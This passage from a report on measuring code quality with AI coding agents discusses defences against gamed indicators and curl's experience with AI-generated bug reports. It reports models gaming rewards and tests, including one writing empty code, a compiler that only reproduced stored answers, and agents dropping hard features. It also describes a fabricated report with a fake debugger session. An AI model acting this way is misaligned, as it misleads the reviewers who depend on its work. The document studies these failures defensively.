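Conventions for clean code developed around human limits. People struggle to keep five nested conditions in mind, and they find a function easier to follow when it fits on one screen. An agent can read 2,000 lines without getting tired, but every token adds to the cost of running it, and it usually starts each task with no memory of the last one. Some conventions may therefore matter less for agents, and others more.

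Good names seem to help both. Trivedi and Schmitt cite an experiment in which replacing meaningful names with uninformative ones cut GPT-4o's accuracy in summarising classes from 87.3% to 58.7%. Agents also find code by searching for words, so a name like `normalize_query` can save them from reading several files.

The case for small functions is weaker. Splitting a large function helped in the bytecode library but slightly raised the cost in Genie. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* argues that code written for people also suits AI tools, but it found a clear advantage only in the mid-sized models. It also found no meaningful relationship between CodeHealth and perplexity, so CodeHealth mostly doesn't penalise the features that make code hard for a language model to predict.

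Human readability would still matter if agents did most of the maintenance. Borg and colleagues argue that developers must remain able to change code by hand, whoever wrote it. A team that can't follow its own payment system can't repair it when an agent fails to. For such a system, a team should validate an indicator against changes made by both people and agents, and might sensibly accept a higher token bill for code that its developers can read. For a small internal script that only agents will edit, it may be enough to validate the indicator against the agent's success rate and costs.

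Chapados and colleagues point out that we do not know whether human ideas of clean code should apply to agents. They propose a benchmark with long sequences of change requests that no model has seen. It would compare the correctness and cost of later changes to code written with and without quality feedback. If developers made some of those changes by hand, the benchmark could also show which properties help people but not agents.

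## Making indicators harder to satisfy without real quality

An indicator that tracks quality in today's code may stop doing so once authors and agents start optimising for it. Several defences can slow this down, but most are justified by practice or arithmetic, and researchers have tested only a few in experiments.

| Defence | How it works | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Keeps some checks out of the author's sight | Experiments with coding agents |
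| Gating | Counts quality scores only for code that works | Experiments in training models |
| Diversifying | Combines measures that make different errors | Mostly a calculation |
| Auditing | Has somebody review a random sample in depth | A calculation |
| Restoring cost or accountability | Makes careless work expensive, or traceable to a person | Practice in open source projects |
| Evidence of use | Favours software that people have already used | A proposal |

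### Withholding tests and metrics

An agent can't fit its code to tests it has never seen, so a team can protect itself by withholding some of its tests until the agent has finished. On SpecBench, held-out tests exposed the C compiler that only reproduced stored answers.

Separating whoever writes the code from whoever writes the checks also helps. Hamidi and colleagues found that a model wrote better assertions when it saw the task description but not the code. Two agents running the same model may still misread a request the same way, so a person should read the expected results wherever the request is ambiguous.

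Held-out tests become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose an agent writes fifty equally good versions of an image resizer, and chance moves each version's held-out score with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the fifty scores will be almost 7 points too high on average. A team that picks the top scorer needs fresh tests to measure how good that version is. If the team tells the agent which hidden tests failed, the agent can tailor its code to them, so they no longer work as held-out tests.

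Hidden tests are awkward for open source projects, whose tests are usually public. A maintainer who keeps tests private has to run them personally and explain each failure without revealing the test. Hidden tests can also reject correct code, as OpenAI's audits found, and contributors can't point out a mistake in a test they can't see.

Withholding does nothing about indicators that have become cheap for everyone, such as a good README.

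### Counting quality only when the code works

With gating, a program earns credit for tidiness only if it works. The training experiments showed that a reward for quality alone can teach a model to write empty code. This doesn't always happen, but a gate guards against it and takes little effort to add.

Weak tests let wrong code through, and ranking the code that passes by analyser warnings may then favour the wrong versions. Suppose an agent writes 100 versions of an image resizer, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong, and the tests let through one in twenty of the wrong ones. Only two of the 62 versions that pass are wrong. But if those two are wrong because they leave out a rare image format, they are also shorter, so they may trigger fewer warnings and both rank at the top.

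A gate also has to test the evidence, not just check that it was supplied. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a report submitted in May 2025 to curl, a widely used program for transferring data over networks. The report claimed a new security hole and included code to trigger it and output from a debugger. But the function it named did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. The report would have passed a rule that only required such code.

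Teams can add gates as they discover what goes wrong. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) studies a software engineering professor, one of the researchers, who spent 12 weeks using agents to build a system that makes teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities. When a kind of failure kept recurring, he added a permanent check for it on later changes or redesigned the system so that it could not occur.

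The project had 420,000 lines of production code and 1.16 million lines of tests, linter rules, documentation and agent tools, or nearly three supporting lines for each line of production code. Davis and colleagues offer this as a theory for others to test. The case involves one expert and no comparison project, so it shows that somebody can work this way, but not that it produces better software than other methods.

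### Measures with different errors

Averaging several measures helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose each of k measures equals true quality plus an error with a variance of 1, and any two errors have a correlation of r. The sum of the errors then has k variances of 1 and k(k − 1) covariances of r. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average error:

(k + k(k − 1)r) / k² = r + (1 − r)/k

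More measures shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first one untouched. If true quality also has a variance of 1, the results are as follows:

| Measures averaged | Correlation between errors | Variance of the average error | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Combining a hundred measures that share most of their error works no better than combining four. Comment density, docstring completeness and a clean linter result would all overrate `fit_within`, the function that enlarges small images contrary to its documentation. A panel of LLM judges may also share an error if a comment reading "correct code" sways all of them. A held-out test, an attempted attack and a timed change by another developer are less likely to share errors.

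In the best available test of this idea, Egashira and colleagues combined agents' test suites from three models. The combined suite caught only slightly more planted faults than the best single suite, so the models had mostly missed the same faults.

A team can estimate r only by comparing its measures with a criterion, and the estimate may change once an agent optimises for those measures. An agent that drops a difficult feature improves its program's warning count, complexity, size and speed at once, so errors that occurred separately in ordinary code now occur together. Requiring a minimum score on each measure, including a test of the feature, is safer than using an average, in which three good scores can offset a bad one.

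### Auditing a random sample

Reviewers who choose which changes to read closely by how they look may skip faulty ones that look polished. A team can let most changes through on its usual checks and have someone examine a random sample in depth, since a random draw is as likely to pick a polished change as a plain one.

Suppose 10 of 100 changes are bad. The probability that a random sample of n changes contains none of them is

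C(90, n) / C(100, n)

where C(a, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from a. This is 5.5% for 24 changes and 4.8% for 25, so a team must review 25 changes to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad one. A simpler formula, 0.9ⁿ, treats every draw as having the same 10% chance of being bad. It gives 29, which is right for a long stream of changes and slightly too high for a batch of 100.

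| Situation | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10 bad changes in a batch of 100 | 25 |
| A long stream in which 10% are bad | 29 |
| The same stream, if the reviewer recognises only half the bad changes | 59 |
| 2 bad changes in a batch of 100 | 78 |

At half an hour each, 25 reviews take twelve and a half hours. On average, they will find only two or three of the ten bad changes, and the others will stay in the code. An audit is therefore better for estimating how often the usual checks fail than for removing bad changes, and if the result is bad, the team should review the other 75. If a perfect reviewer finds nothing wrong in 25 changes, the team can be fairly confident that fewer than ten of the 100 are bad, but not that all are good.

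The team should draw the sample after authors submit their work. Otherwise, authors can take care with only the changes they know somebody will read. Sampled audits are also poor protection against rare disasters, so a team with a payment system should have somebody read every change to the payment code and sample the rest.

No experiment discussed here compared random audits of agents' code with other uses of the same review time. But METR's study suggests that audits could find problems the tests miss, since maintainers who reviewed patches carefully would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests.

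### What curl tried

Projects that accept work from strangers can also try to discourage careless submissions. Curl tried this repeatedly, and it is hard to tell what worked.

From 2019 curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security holes, from $500 for a minor one to $10,000 for a critical one. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. But the share of reports that curl confirmed fell from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025, as people sent in whatever a language model told them. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, and his colleagues tried a series of remedies:

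| When | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | Reporters had to declare any use of AI | This worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it |
| Before 2026 | Curl banned people who sent in AI reports | They could open new accounts |
| End of January 2026 | Curl stopped paying, and moved reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling them, to GitHub | Fewer reports arrived at first |
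| March | Curl returned to HackerOne, still without paying | Reports became much better and more numerous |
| July | Curl took no vulnerability reports for a month | The maintainers recovered |
| October | Each contributor could have only two open pull requests | Too recent to judge |
| 26 October | Minor vulnerabilities had to go through public issues | Too recent to judge |

Better AI models are a more likely cause of the improvement in curl's reports than the end of its bounty, although ending the bounty may have helped. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring, but that every one of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI, so people relying on AI had not stopped submitting them. In *High-Quality Chaos*, he lists more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, whose developers told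 him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Curl's decision to end its bounty can't explain the change in those projects.

Better reports did not solve the workload problem either. By the spring, curl was receiving more than one report a day, about twice the rate of 2025, and in one week in October it received about ten a day. Many describe a real flaw that hardly matters, such as one that appears only with a combination of options no application would use. Code that triggers a bug shows that the bug exists, but not that it threatens anyone. In one audit that produced 45 findings, the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs.

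This flood led to the rule of 26 October. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hopes that more people will help assess and fix minor flaws if they are discussed publicly. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. The drawback is that attackers get slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws.

The July pause had clearer results for the maintainers than for security. According to *What the bliss taught us* (2026), they told visitors to come back in August and spent the month resting and reviewing features they had neglected. No paying customer reported trouble. The account was published on 3 August, too early to know whether attackers had benefited.

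Curl has so far decided against charging for reports, because international payments and refunds would add work and a fee might put off people with real findings. A refundable fee would satisfy Spence's condition, though. A commenter on Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 for a report and paying back $20 if it was real. Someone whose reports are right 80% of the time would gain $6 per report on average, while someone who is right 5% of the time would lose $9. The proposal depends on maintainers judging reports fairly, and they would still have to read them.

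### Limits and vouching

The limit of two open pull requests per contributor applies whether or not the contributor uses AI. In *Daniel's week* for 24 October, Stenberg (2026) explains that AI-assisted pull requests had risen steeply and varied in quality, and that he would rather see each one done properly before the next arrives. The limit makes productive regular contributors wait but doesn't affect a newcomer with a single fix. A contributor would get round it by using a second account.

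Hora and Robbes found that some projects go further by closing pull requests automatically, requiring approval before anyone may submit one, or no longer accepting them at all. They point out that nobody knows how much such rules hinder legitimate contributors.

Mitchell Hashimoto, who develops the terminal program Ghostty, published a system called Vouch in February 2026. Willison (2026) reported on his link blog that people cannot contribute to a project that uses Vouch until somebody there has vouched for them, and that a project can "denounce" very bad users to block them. Each project decides who may vouch and on what grounds. Vouching restores effort that agents had removed, because a stranger must first persuade a person whose judgement others can see.

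A vouching rule mainly burdens newcomers, including careful ones. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 67.5% of AI-assisted pull requests came from contributors who owned none of the project's code. Maintainers may have known some of them in other ways, but a vouching rule would still require many to find a sponsor first. No study seems to have measured whether Vouch reduces bad contributions or how many good ones it turns away.

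A vouch also applies to an account, so it is weak evidence of the quality of the next change that the account's owner lets an agent write. Vouches can themselves become an indicator. Projects keep their Vouch lists in plain text files, and a developer posting as rosslazer in *Show HN* combined these files into a reputation score that gives more weight to vouches from repositories with more stars. The developer planned to use the score to approve contributors automatically. Somebody could then create a repository, buy stars for it and vouch for their own accounts.

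### Disclosure and a named owner

Disclosure rules are meant to help maintainers decide how carefully to review a change. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of how projects govern AI contributions, finds that these rules save maintainers some of the work of determining how a change was made. Contributors have to supply that information, and they may fear worse treatment for being honest.

That fear creates a problem that is clear from Spence's model. If disclosing AI use brings harsher review, honest users face that review, while dishonest users avoid it by leaving the box blank. At curl, honest disclosure lasted for only three or four reports.

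Some projects try to remove the penalty. *AI Generated Code Isn’t Cheating* (2026) presents a form from Mozilla.ai on which contributors tick whether they used no AI, used it for drafting or had it write everything, and then name the model and tool. All three answers are acceptable. Reviewers can be blunter about code that nobody wrote by hand, and may suggest a better prompt. Terraform, a tool for managing servers, even promises faster processing to agents that identify themselves in the title, according to the rules that Hora and Robbes collected. (Faster processing could of course mean faster rejection.)

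Across 5,682 GitHub repositories for the packages that other software depends on most, only 4.13% of commits in the first half of 2026 were explicitly marked as involving AI. The monthly share rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. These figures exclude undeclared use, so they are a minimum, not an estimate, of how much AI wrote.

Much of the increase came from Claude Code, which was named as a co-author on 97 commits in December and 2,037 in March. Similar marks from other tools hardly changed. Claude Code can add the mark itself, so many of these disclosures may reflect the tool's settings more than a developer's decision. Ten repositories accounted for 41% of the marks, and most active repositories had none. An unmarked commit is therefore almost no evidence that a person wrote the code.

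Even when a mark is accurate, it may not change how people review the code, since the experiments on labels described earlier disagree.

If a named person must answer for each change, reviewers don't need to determine who typed it. That person, unlike a coding agent, has a reputation to lose. But people can put their names on changes they don't understand. Ghostty tells people not to contribute if they can't explain their changes without the help of AI. Stenberg suspects that some contributors paste in long AI-written explanations because they don't understand what their agent produced. Mozilla.ai asks people to answer reviewers themselves for this reason, though a reviewer can't verify that they do. Accountability probably works best inside a company or a long-standing team, where the person responsible will still be around when the code fails.

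### Evidence of use

Willison would value a quickly built tool much more if its author had used it every day for the past two weeks. For business software, he would want at least two other very large companies to have used it successfully for six months.

Using a program tests it in ways its author never thought of, but two weeks is a short trial. If a fault appears on average once in 200 runs, someone who runs the program ten times a day for two weeks has about a 50% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.995¹⁴⁰). Among a hundred such users, at least one would almost certainly see it, provided that they use the program in the way that triggers it. The evidence is also limited to what the users did. One person's success in resizing holiday photographs is little evidence that an image resizer works on scanned documents.

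New projects are at a disadvantage because people wait for others to use them first. An author can be the first user, and a company can start with a task where failure would be harmless, but both take time. A rule of adopting a project only after two large companies have used it works only if some companies don't follow it.

Usage is also easy to fake, because a script can inflate download counts much as merchants inflate stars. A named user whom a buyer can call is harder to invent. Willison's idea remains a proposal, and no study seems to have compared defects in agent-built tools that their authors had used and tools they had not.

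Even very widely used software can still contain undiscovered faults. Curl is almost thirty years old and runs in up to 30 billion installations, yet in late October 2026 its maintainers had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication. Severe vulnerabilities have been rare, with none published between October 2023 and the spring of 2026. Long use seems to have exposed the faults that arise in ordinary work better than those that an attacker, or an AI model trying every combination of options, might find.
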